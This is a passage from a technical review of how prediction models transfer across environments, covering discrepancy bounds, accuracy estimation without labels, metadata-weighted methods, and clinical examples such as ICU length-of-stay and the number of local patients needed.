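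Mansour and colleagues also analyse squared error for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training cases and penalises complicated fits. If source and target have the same relation between inputs and outcomes, and the model class contains it, the losses of the source-trained model and a target-trained one differ at every input by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}/\rho}$, where $\mathrm{disc}$ is the discrepancy and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty shrinks this bound by making all models alike, whether or not they predict well. If the relations differ, the bound gains a term proportional to the typical difference between them on the source's inputs, which remains even when the discrepancy is zero.

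In *Domain Adaptation and Sample Bias Correction*, Cortes and Mohri (2013) extended this work on regression. They prove that for squared error and certain very flexible kernels, zero discrepancy means that the source and target inputs have the same distribution. With simpler classes, different distributions can have zero discrepancy. To capture differences in the relation itself, they add a quantity $\eta$. Each model in the class has a largest deviation from the target's relation on the target's sample and a largest deviation from the source's relation on the source's sample, and $\eta$ is the smallest sum of the two for any model in the class. It plays much the same role as $\lambda$, which they say "cannot be estimated from data", and it too requires knowing the target's relation.

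### Why a bound need not rank the sources

A bound limits a source's worst-case error, but its actual error may be far lower. If one source has a bound of 5 and another a bound of 10, their actual errors could be 4 and 1.

For linear models under squared error, if the coefficient vector has length at most $\Lambda$, the discrepancy is $4\Lambda^2$ times the largest gap, in any one direction, between the second-moment matrices $M_s$ and $M_t$ from the formula for excess error. In the parabola example, a class large enough to include the target's own best line needs $\Lambda$ of about 8. The discrepancies are then about 1,690 for the farther source and 1,080 for the nearer one. They rank the sources correctly but are far larger than the actual errors, which are 17.3 and 1.34. The discrepancies are also the same for the relation with the detour, where the farther source is perfect.

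The discrepancy is also symmetric, while transfer often isn't. Between the streets with the best and worst sensors, the discrepancy is 39.6 (with $\Lambda=1$), but moving the model one way adds 7.36 to the error and moving it the other way adds 0.74.

Some researchers object that these bounds are far too gloomy. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, start from the observation that many large models work well on targets that are clearly different from their training data, which the theory rarely predicts. They assume instead that some way of describing the inputs makes source and target look alike and lets one rule classify both, and they ask how much data it takes to find it. In their illustration, each case is a point on a plane and the right description is either its horizontal or its vertical coordinate:

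- If only one coordinate classifies the source well, source data alone identify it.
- If both do, but one of them puts the target's points far from the source's, unlabelled target data rule that one out.
- If both classify the source well and both bring the target close to it, the analyst needs some target outcomes, though probably only a few.

Transfer can succeed even when source and target do not overlap at all in the original inputs. In the parabola example, an analyst who adds $X^2$ as an input can train on either source and make no error between 2 and 3. A large discrepancy therefore does not necessarily mean that transfer will fail. But success depends on having a suitable description of the inputs among the candidates, which nobody can check from source data alone. The results on transfer without overlap also cover only classification with clearly separated classes. *Generalization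 Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang, 2026) describes the general difficulty as a trade-off between assumptions broad enough for realistic shifts and bounds tight enough to be useful.

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* compared about 40 measures, including the terms of these bounds, with the test error of image classifiers in unfamiliar environments. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Source error had a correlation of 0.71. The measures based on the distances of Ben-David and colleagues reached at most about 0.15, and adding source error to them, as the bound does, didn't raise the correlation above that. Noise in the estimates doesn't fully explain this result. When the simpler distance was estimated repeatedly on two of the datasets,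 the average was about 22 times the standard deviation, but that distance still ranked models poorly.

The high figure for source error probably reflects differences in how well the classifiers had learned, which would explain why it seems to contradict the parabola example. A poorly trained model tends to predict poorly in every environment. When an analyst compares sources, however, each model is already the best for its own source, so its error there mostly reflects how hard that source is to predict.

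### Predicting a classifier's accuracy without outcomes

Bounds are meant to hold in the worst case, whereas a newer line of work tries to estimate the actual error in the target from unlabelled cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove when this is possible. Even if the analyst knows the source's joint distribution and the target's inputs perfectly, a method can determine every classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between outcome and inputs in the target. Estimating the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor.

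Covariate shift is one assumption that suffices, provided the source covers the target's inputs. Another is label shift, in which the shares of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which one source and one set of target inputs are consistent with both assumptions. The same classifier has a different error rate under each, so any method that is right under one is wrong under the other. Streets A and B are the same kind of case with a numeric outcome.

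Garg and colleagues' practical method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the probabilities a classifier assigns to its answers. If a model is right on 80 per cent of fresh source cases, the analyst finds the confidence level that 80 per cent of those cases exceed. If 65 per cent of the target's cases exceed that level, the predicted target accuracy is 65 per cent. The method assumes that the same threshold separates right from wrong answers in both places. In their tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

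Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ATC and nine other methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they ranked the models by predicted performance and calculated the rank correlation with the true ranking. Besides ATC, the better methods included Agreement, which relies on how often different models give the same answer, and COTT, which compares the predicted classes in the target with the true classes in the validation data. A selection of the results:

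| Dataset | What differs from the training data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and the like | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | How the data were collected | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Patient demographics | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

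Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used for testing, and often failed on natural shifts. A method whose scores correlate negatively with the models' performance is worse than no information, because an analyst using it would tend to pick the poorer models. NICO++ is an exception among the natural shifts, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is because its changes of background are mainly covariate shift, which fits the theory. They attribute the worst failures to misleading associations in the training data. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most of the blond people in the training data are women, so models learn the wrong rule and misclassify blond men with a confidence that gives no sign of the error.

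The benchmark keeps the target fixed, as any comparison of sources must, but the models it ranks differ mainly in architecture, pretraining and random seed. It therefore tests the choice among models with much the same training data. Choosing among sources could well be harder, because models from different sources can differ in the relation they learned as well as in how well they learned it.

### Estimating error when the outcome is a number

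ATC has no direct counterpart in regression. A classifier's confidence estimates the chance that its answer is right. An ordinary regression model outputs a number such as 47 without a probability, and its predictions are hardly ever exactly right. Counting the cases above a threshold also doesn't measure how large the errors are.

Importance weighting does carry over. The analyst applies the weights to the squared errors on fresh source data and averages the weighted errors. In the invented example with graduates, the resulting estimate of the target's MSE is 0.20, but the actual MSE was 0.26 because part of the shift was concept shift. In the parabola example, the weights don't exist because neither source has any cases between 2 and 3.

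Some networks also output a variance with each prediction, and the average variance over the target's inputs can serve as an estimate of the MSE. But the networks learn this variance from source outcomes. A model trained on the street with the best sensor would output a variance of 0.09 for every case, though its actual error is 8.27 on street A and 0.91 on street B. The model from the street with the worst sensor would output 0.91, which is correct on A but only about a ninth of its actual error on B. An analyst who relied on these variances would always choose the model from the street with the best sensor.

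One can also train several models and see how much their predictions differ in the target. Large disagreement suggests that the source data don't determine the answer there, but small disagreement can be misleading when all the models share the same flaw. With 1,000 source cases between 0 and 1, lines fitted to different samples would typically differ from their average by only about 0.02 in the target, while all of them would be about 4 too low. Adding a quadratic to the set would make the problem obvious. Disagreement therefore reveals poor coverage only when the models extrapolate differently, and it can't reveal concept shift if every model learns the same relation from the same source.

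An analyst who has outcomes from many earlier environments can instead learn which features were associated with large errors in past transfers, much as features of the source lotteries predicted how the random forest would do relative to prospect theory. However, the link between a feature and the error can differ from one kind of shift to another, so a rule learned from earlier targets may fail on a new kind of target. Garg and colleagues raise this objection for classifiers, and it also applies to models that predict numbers.

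### Location and time

Metadata, meaning facts about an environment as a whole, may contain information that the inputs lack. For example, a record of which sensor model each street uses could distinguish street A from street B when no amount of sensor readings would. Metadata are usually less specific, such as a place or a date, and the analyst has to assume that environments close in place or time behave alike.

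In *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) built this assumption into a method called D3G. It trains a neural network with a shared main part and a separate output stage, or head, for each source. For a new target, it averages the predictions of all the heads, giving more weight to those from closely related sources. Part of each weight comes directly from metadata, such as the distance between two places, and part from a small network that learns from the metadata which environments are alike. D3G also trains the heads of related sources to predict each other's outcomes, which helps sources with little data.

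One of their tests is a regression task. It uses weather data from 48 US states to predict the next six months' temperatures from the previous six. Each state is an environment, and its location is the metadata. The mean squared errors were:

| Method | Northern states to southern | Eastern states to western |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.445 | 0.328 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.429 | 0.262 |
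| TRO | 0.371 | 0.281 |
| D3G | 0.342 | 0.236 |

D3G reduced the error by 23 per cent in one direction and 28 per cent in the other compared with ordinary training. Its lead over the next-best method was 8 and 10 per cent. TRO, which came second in the move south, also learns models for specific environments. The lead in the move west, 0.026, is well within the reported spread of 0.063 for D3G's result. All the methods received the location as an input, so D3G's improvement over ordinary training comes from how it uses the location, not merely from having it.

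The theory behind D3G assumes that the heads of two environments differ by no more than a constant times the distance between their metadata. It also requires sources near the target. In an artificial classification task with 15 environments, D3G was much more accurate than competing methods, but failed on targets that had no training environment nearby. A state in the far south is similarly hard because every source lies north of it.

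Geographic closeness can also mislead. Yao and colleagues classified building and land use in Asian countries from satellite images. Turkey is close to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but European styles have influenced its architecture, and the learned part of the weights linked it less strongly to both countries. Using learned weights alone was riskier. In the Asian data, accuracy in the worst-performing country was 26.9 per cent when all the heads counted equally, 27.4 per cent with weights from geography, 21.2 per cent with learned weights alone, and 28.1 per cent with both. In their other three classification tests, learned weights alone did better than equal weights but worse than weights from fixed metadata.

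The river studies also gave mixed results. The nearest donor basins worked best in France but not in Japan, where gauges were sparser. Distance is useful where the factors that drive the relation change gradually across the map, as climate and rock often do, and where there are enough sources for one to be close.

### Similarity learned from the target's inputs

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, also weight separate models by how close their sources are to the target, but they measure closeness from the inputs. Their method, LADDER, trains a network to produce two descriptions of each photograph, one of content and one of style. Each source has its own classifier, which takes the content description as input. The style description captures what distinguishes one environment from another, such as lighting or vegetation. At the target, LADDER compares the distribution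 of styles in the unlabelled photographs with that of each source and gives more weight to the classifiers from the closest sources.

They tested it on satellite photographs, with each year as a source, and on photographs from wildlife cameras, with 64 camera locations as sources. The table gives the percentage of target photographs classified correctly:

| Method | Satellite photographs | Wildlife cameras |
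|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all sources | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 |
| LADDER, nearest source only | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| LADDER, weights by closeness | 50.2 | 61.7 |

On the satellite data, most of the improvement over ordinary training remains when every source gets the same weight, so knowing which years look most like the target contributed little. On the wildlife data, the weights add 17 percentage points, and the single location most similar to the target does much better than an equal mixture of all 64. This is fairly direct evidence that one can identify a good source from unlabelled inputs. Camera locations differ in habitat and animals, and the style of the photographs probably reflects both.

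However, overall accuracy gives more weight to common species. On a score that counts every species equally, LADDER got 11.6, barely more than ordinary training (11.2) and less than ARM-CML (14.7), another method that uses unlabelled target photographs. Some of LADDER's advantage may therefore come from identifying which common animals are likely at a location.

Jiang and colleagues state that their method succeeds only if environments with similar styles also have similar prediction rules and the sources cover the target well enough. They have tested it only on classification. A regression version would fail on streets A and B because their inputs are identical, so it would have to give each source the same weight on both streets.

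## Deploying a model trained in one environment

Inputs, places and dates often fail to identify the best source. How much this matters depends on how much of a model's error comes from the training data rather than from other choices, such as the algorithm. Research on causes of death has measured both contributions.

### Training site or algorithm?

When someone dies outside a hospital, an interviewer can ask a relative about the symptoms, and an algorithm can then assign a likely cause of death. This procedure is a verbal autopsy. Clark, Li and McCormick (2018), in *Quantifying the Contributions of Training Data and Algorithm Logic to the Performance*, used 7,841 adult deaths from six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. All the deaths had occurred in hospitals, so each had a certified cause, one of 34. They trained five algorithms at each site and tested them at every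 site, which gives $6\times 6\times 5=180$ scores on each of four measures of accuracy. They then fitted an additive model,

$$Y_{ijk}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\delta_k+\gamma\,\mathbf 1_{i=j}+\varepsilon_{ijk},$$

where $Y_{ijk}$ is the score of algorithm $k$ trained at site $i$ and tested at site $j$. The term $\alpha_i$ belongs to the training site, $\beta_j$ to the test site and $\delta_k$ to the algorithm, while $\gamma$ is the bonus for training and testing at the same site. An analysis of variance divides the variation in the scores among these terms.

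The same-site bonus explained most of the variation. But Clark and colleagues tested the same-site models on the models' own training deaths, so those scores overstate how well the models would perform on new deaths from the same site. Without the same-site scores, the training site explained more of the variation than the algorithm did on three of the four measures. When they also resampled the test deaths to vary the mix of causes, the training site still explained at least about as much as the algorithm on those three. The exception was a measure that weights rare and common causes equally.

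The five algorithms are versions of only three methods, so the study may understate how much algorithms can differ. The additive model also has no term for a source that suits one target but not another, so any such effect ends up in the residual $\varepsilon$.

Verbal autopsy is classification. For a numeric outcome, the earlier comparison of crowd counters allows a similar calculation. For each target it gives the errors of two algorithms, DM-Count and GBDGC, each trained on two outside datasets. The variation in the logarithms of those errors divides as follows:

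| Target | Training set | Algorithm | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| ShanghaiTech B | 9% | 57% | 34% |
| UCF-QNRF | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| All three | 54% | 33% | 13% |

The last column is large for B because the newer algorithm helped far more with one source than with the other. The comparison includes only two sources and two algorithms, so the shares depend heavily on which ones it includes, and these two algorithms are six years apart.

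Cancer drug researchers have also tested models on every combination of source and target study. *A cross-study analysis of drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (2021) did this with three models and concluded that testing within a single study probably overestimates how useful such models are. In the comparison by Partin and colleagues, the model HiDRA did well within datasets but much worse across them, while UNO did well in both. The algorithm matters there too, but no algorithm made CCLE or gCSI a good source overall.

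### One environment is a sample of one

Suppose hospitals differ only in the average level of the outcome. A patient's outcome is a linear function of the inputs, plus an offset shared by everyone in that hospital, plus individual noise. The offsets and the noise are normally distributed, with variances $\tau^2=4$ and $\sigma^2=1$. A model trained on plenty of data from one hospital includes that hospital's offset in its predictions, so its MSE there is 1. In another hospital, its MSE is 1 plus the squared difference between the two offsets. This MSE averages 9, but it is below 4.6 in half of all new hospitals and above 32 in one in 20.

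Training data from one hospital contain no information about how much the offset varies between hospitals. The home error would also be 1 if all hospitals had the same offset. A million more patients from the same hospital would not distinguish that case from one where the offsets differ, because the sample size for estimating the spread between environments is the number of environments.

With $K$ hospitals of equal size, $N$ patients in total and $p$ independent inputs, the expected MSE in a new hospital is roughly

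$$\sigma^2+\tau^2+\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Only the last term depends on the number of patients. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, derive a general version and simulate it with these variances and ten inputs:

| Hospitals | Patients in total | Simulated MSE | Rough formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 5.47 | 5.45 |
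| 10 | 1,000 | 5.45 | 5.41 |
| 5 | 200 | 5.90 | 5.85 |
| 40 | 200 | 5.21 | 5.15 |

Training on five times as many patients from the same ten hospitals barely reduced the error. Spreading 200 patients over 40 hospitals instead of 5 reduced it much more. Adding more training hospitals cannot bring the error below 5, because the new hospital's offset remains unknown.

These figures come from a mixed model, which treats each hospital's offset as a random draw. Compared with ordinary regression on the pooled data, it reduced the error in new hospitals by 1 to 17 per cent, and reduced it most when there were many inputs.

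Training in few environments can also make irrelevant features look useful, as *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) explains for linear regression. Suppose the brand of scanner a hospital uses is unrelated to how ill its patients are. Across $D$ hospitals, the two will still typically have a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{D-1}$, which is 0.5 for five hospitals and 0.1 for 101. A model trained in the five hospitals may therefore use scanner brand to predict severity, and adding more patients from those hospitals would only make the pattern look more certain.

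Five environments also give a poor estimate of the spread of the offsets. If the offsets are normal and the analyst observes them exactly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 44 environments, as in the lottery data, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.3 times.

### What an average hides

The usual way to test a model across environments is to hold out each one in turn, train on the rest and test on the one held out. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. According to *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis*, poor results in some studies may identify populations the model does not suit and justify excluding them. Excluding them is reasonable if nobody will use the model there, but otherwise it removes the best evidence of where the model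 fails.

Many papers report only the average over the held-out environments. *DGSAM* (2025) warns that targets very similar to the sources can raise this average and hide failures elsewhere, and it recommends also reporting the spread. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn. For the starting level of patients' disease trajectories, the average $R^2$ was a modest 0.317, but the values for individual centres ranged from 0.034, where the model was nearly useless, to 0.620. These values were unrelated to the size of the centre.

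*REVELIO* (2025) predicts how mentally demanding a task is for the person doing it, and scores the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving the target out of training lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.09 on three targets. On the fourth, a driving task, the score fell by at least 0.47, so it was at most 0.53, which is at best slightly better than guessing. The average drop of about 0.17 is not close to the drop on any of the four targets.

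A confidence interval for the average can also mislead. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins, tested in 12 studies. On average, it predicted 1.02 times as many cases as occurred, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 to 1.32. That interval is for the average ratio, so the ratio in a single study can easily fall outside it. If the studies had about equal weight in the average, a single study's ratio would typically have been between 0.65 and 1.6, though sampling noise accounts for some of that range.

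Average transfer error can rank sources wrongly. In the invented matrix of three streets at the start, the models from streets A, B and C have average transfer errors of 15, 13 and 11. C has the lowest average, but that average excludes street C, which is the hardest street for every model. After subtracting each target's local error, the average excess errors are 3.5, 2 and 6.5, so B is the best source. C also has the lowest worst-case raw error, at 15, but the highest worst-case excess error, at 11.

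Reporting every pair lets readers make such corrections and look up the target most like their own. The worst case and the spread help someone whose target is not in the table, but the observed worst case is not a limit. If a model has been through eight hospitals and a ninth comes from the same population, there is a one in nine chance that its error will be the highest yet. (The forecast intervals for the lottery pools extend this reasoning to a whole error matrix.)

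### Why clinical models fail in new hospitals

Doctors have known about this problem for as long as they have had such models. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the history back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease. The model failed on data from elsewhere. Adding a new hospital's data to the training set can restore performance there, but performance may again be close to random at a third hospital.

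The modeller can control some causes. A model may have overfitted, or its training data may contain information that nobody would have when making the prediction. The new hospital may also define the outcome differently. A sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of health-record software, lost accuracy partly because outside researchers used a more careful definition of sepsis.

Users may also ask a question the model was never trained to answer. A well-known model predicted which pneumonia patients would survive with hospital care, and its developers hoped to use it to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma had good survival rates in the data because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, but they would have been in far more danger at home. A model trained on data from more hospitals with the same practice would still have underestimated that danger.

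Other causes are differences in patients and in how hospitals collect data. Patients in different places differ in diet, genetics and exposure to causes of disease. Doctors also order tests when they suspect something is wrong, so the presence of a test result is itself information about the patient. What it indicates depends on local habits, much as what a sensor reading indicated depended on the street. A flexible model can even base its predictions partly on which machine took an X-ray.

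Removing all such patterns would make a model more stable, but Lasko and colleagues warn that it could ruin the model's accuracy if most clinical data contain them. They also know of no experiment that measures how many failures come from avoidable mistakes and how many from real differences between hospitals.

### Predicting how long patients stay

Hospitals want to predict length of stay in intensive care, a numeric outcome, so they can plan beds and staff. Most studies in the review *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* tested their models only within the institution that supplied the training data, so their results don't show how much a model's error varies between hospitals.

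Zhang and colleagues used data on 53,561 stays in 206 hospitals from eICU, a US database. Differences between hospitals accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of length of stay. A model might therefore lose little accuracy in a typical new hospital, at least from differences in average length of stay.

They made their test much harder by ranking hospitals by how far their average stay was from the overall average, then holding out the 20 most unusual and training on the next 10. Ordinary regression had an MSE of 0.223 on new stays in the training hospitals and 0.560 in the held-out ones, so its predictions were typically off by factors of 1.6 and 2.1. The mixed model reduced these MSEs to 0.201 and 0.532.

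The selection used the outcome, so the gap is not an estimate for a typical hospital. The median held-out hospital also had only about 18 stays, compared with a median of 138 across the whole database, and small hospitals can have unusual averages by chance. The result is still useful for showing how a model does in the most unusual hospitals available, as long as nobody reads it as an average.

The evidence on which algorithms to use in new hospitals is mixed. TU Dresden (2026) reports that in European and US intensive care, simpler models often transferred more reliably than complex ones and needed less local data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) reports the opposite result in UK Biobank, a large British health study. When the training and test groups differed in age, a flexible boosting model predicted smoking better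 than a linear one. Importance weighting helped the linear model but harmed the flexible one.

A plausible explanation is that the British groups differed mainly in age, and a flexible model with 90,000 training cases could learn the relation at most ages. Hospitals also differ in how they test patients and record data, so a flexible model can pick up more patterns specific to one hospital.

### A few outcomes from the target

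Local outcomes can remove the part of the error that no number of outside hospitals can. In the example with $\tau^2=4$ and $\sigma^2=1$, suppose the analyst knows the effects of the inputs and has outcomes for $n$ local patients. The best estimate of the hospital's offset then has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This part of the error is 4 with no local patients, 0.8 with one and 0.1 with ten. Each patient reduces it less when hospitals differ less. If 3 per cent of the variation lies between hospitals, as in the length-of-stay data, it takes about 34 patients to halve this part of the error. Learning how the effects of the inputs differ takes more patients than learning a difference in level.

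Londschien and colleagues used a similar compromise for their linear models. They chose the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i\in\text{target}}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\alpha\,\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{source}}\rVert^2.$$

A large $\alpha$ keeps the model close to the imported one, and a small $\alpha$ fits it mostly to the local data. For models built from decision trees, the splits learned elsewhere stayed fixed, and only the predicted values at the ends of the branches were updated.

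They then estimated how many local patients the outside data could replace, across two numeric outcomes and two classification tasks. For five of the nine databases, the imported model was about as good as one trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The outside data stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own, although the researchers had to extrapolate for databases smaller than that. The Chinese children's hospital was again the extreme case. There, the imported model was only about as good as one trained on 100 local patients, for both lactate and creatinine.

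Anchor regression, the training method the researchers were testing, made a smaller difference. For creatinine, its decision-tree version reduced the MSE by about 1 per cent at four targets and 3 per cent at the children's hospital. Even a 1 per cent reduction can be useful, since at some targets the best setting roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the imported model. But the researchers found it hard to choose the best setting. Holding out each training database in turn usually favoured a mild setting, which suited similar hospitals but was too weak for very different ones.

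In a scaling law from related work on the same data, quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. For example, a hospital with data on 1,000 of its own patients would gain about as much from adding 1,000 more as from expanding an outside dataset from 100,000 patients to 400,000.

The main drawback of using local outcomes is delay, because staff have to treat patients and record their outcomes before the model can learn from them. The first few dozen patients may also be unrepresentative, for instance if they all come from one ward or one winter. Data collected this year will not reflect changes in practice next year.

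### More training environments

Wang, Wu and Zhang prove in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that some classification problems require many environments, however much data each one supplies. In their worst case, the right label for each input varies at random between environments, and the learner has to find the more common label. Even with unlimited data, an environment provides only one random draw of the label for each input. When the two labels are almost equally common, the excess error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt E$ for $E$ environments, so halving it takes four times as many environments. When one label is clearly more common, the limit is $1/E$.

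They also ran experiments on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so no method can expect more than 75 per cent accuracy from the shapes. Colour is related to the label in the training environments, with a strength and direction that vary, and unrelated to it in the target. The percentages correct were:

| Training environments | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
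|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 71.4 | 59.1 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 66.9 |
| 48 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

Going from four environments to six closed more than half the gap between ordinary training and the 75 per cent ceiling, while going from 48 to 192 added half a percentage point. The invariance method was less accurate throughout. The experiment's design favours adding environments because Wang and colleagues drew them evenly from both sides of the target, so the misleading effects of colour tend to cancel. They would not cancel if someone added twenty hospitals that all differed from the target in the same direction.

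The 2026 experiments in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* have another weakness. The gap between target error and training error usually shrank as sources were added, but a model often fits several sources less closely than one, which raises the training error and shrinks the gap even if the target error stays the same. The smaller gap is therefore weaker evidence for adding sources than it first appears.

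More training data can also fail to reduce error. In *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) distinguish targets inside the convex hull of the sources, whose distributions are mixtures of the source distributions, from targets outside it. A hospital would be inside the hull if 30 per cent of its patients resembled those of one source and 70 per cent those of another. They prove tighter error bounds for targets inside the hull. On targets outside it, their image classifiers' errors sometimes fell with more training data, sometimes stayed flat, and sometimes fell and then rose.

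In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to tell birds from cats using upright photographs and photographs turned by 60 degrees. More training data reduced the error on slightly turned photographs but not reliably on heavily turned ones. Both kinds of target are outside the hull, the set of mixtures of the training environments, because no mixture of upright photographs and photographs turned by 60 degrees produces one turned by 30. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover targets outside the hull, but a model won't necessarily fail on them. An analyst also needs outcomes from the target to confirm that it is inside the hull, because the mixture has to match both the target's inputs and the relation between those inputs and the outcome.

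Comparisons that hold the amount of data fixed are the best test of whether variety itself helps, and their results are modest. In *REVELIO*, training on more domains did not improve transfer in general, though it protected against relying on one bad source. *CHANNELS4WORLD* (2026), on models of how radio signals travel, found only a small difference when it spread the same number of examples over many more environments. That may be because it already had so many environments that the $\tau^2/K$ term was negligible. (The river networks did gain from many-basin training, but there adding basins also added data.)

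### Choosing where to collect data

Convenience is a poor basis for choosing sites when a study can include only a few. Dockès and colleagues note that medical studies often recruit very similar participants, which helps statistical tests but harms prediction for people unlike them. A larger sample recruited in the same way has the same bias. Testing on an independently collected dataset may not reveal this bias, because some groups, such as severely ill patients, may be hard to recruit everywhere.

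Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, proposes a way to choose study sites when the places that will use the results may differ from them in a particular direction, such as having poorer schools. The planner lists the candidate sites with their known characteristics and specifies the direction. An algorithm then picks the set of sites with the smallest worst-case distance from the populations that such a shift could produce. Earlier methods instead try to represent the existing list of sites, for instance by choosing sites whose weighted averages resemble the sites left out.

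Bouyamourn tested the method on simulations based on a Tennessee school experiment and a study of small loans in rural Morocco. The method had lower average bias and squared error than the other methods when the shift went in the direction the planner specified. It was designed for that situation, so the results don't show what happens when the planner specifies the wrong direction.

Both studies estimate a programme's average effect, which is a single number. A prediction model has to capture the relation between inputs and outcome for each kind of person, so it may need different sites. The method also assumes that effects change smoothly with site characteristics, and it cannot use characteristics nobody recorded to choose sites. The closest evidence for prediction comes from choosing which states to survey for income, where source weighting picked useful states from their inputs alone.

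### Monitoring and abstaining

After deployment, a hospital can check the model's errors as outcomes arrive, but it needs many more outcomes to detect a small rise in error than a large one. If the errors are normally distributed and the hospital accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 25 outcomes give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the MSE has doubled. Detecting a 10 per cent rise with the same probability takes about 1,300. Checking after every patient would cause more false alarms unless the hospital raised the threshold for an alarm.

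A high error may only mean that outcomes for the hospital's patients are hard to predict. Checking this by comparing the model with one fitted to the hospital's own data requires more outcome data. Decisions based on the model can also change the outcomes. If doctors prevent a complication that the model predicted, the prediction will look wrong.

Monitoring the inputs gives a faster warning because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. It can detect a new unit of measurement or an unfamiliar group of patients, but it can't distinguish two streets that have identical inputs and different sensors. It is also hard to decide how unusual a whole hospital must be to count as a different environment. *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care* (2022) treats identifying such hospitals in eICU as a separate research problem.

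A model can also abstain, giving no prediction for cases too far from its training data. In the intensive-care data, the average logarithm of creatinine was −0.38 at the children's hospital and between 0.05 and 0.27 in the other eight databases, so even a simple check on age or creatinine would flag many of the children's hospital's patients. Abstaining there would lose little, since a model trained on a small number of local patients can replace the imported one. Elsewhere, abstaining could leave the most unusual patients without a prediction, and their doctors may be the ones who most want one. The check would also let through every patient at a hospital where records look ordinary but doctors order tests for different reasons.
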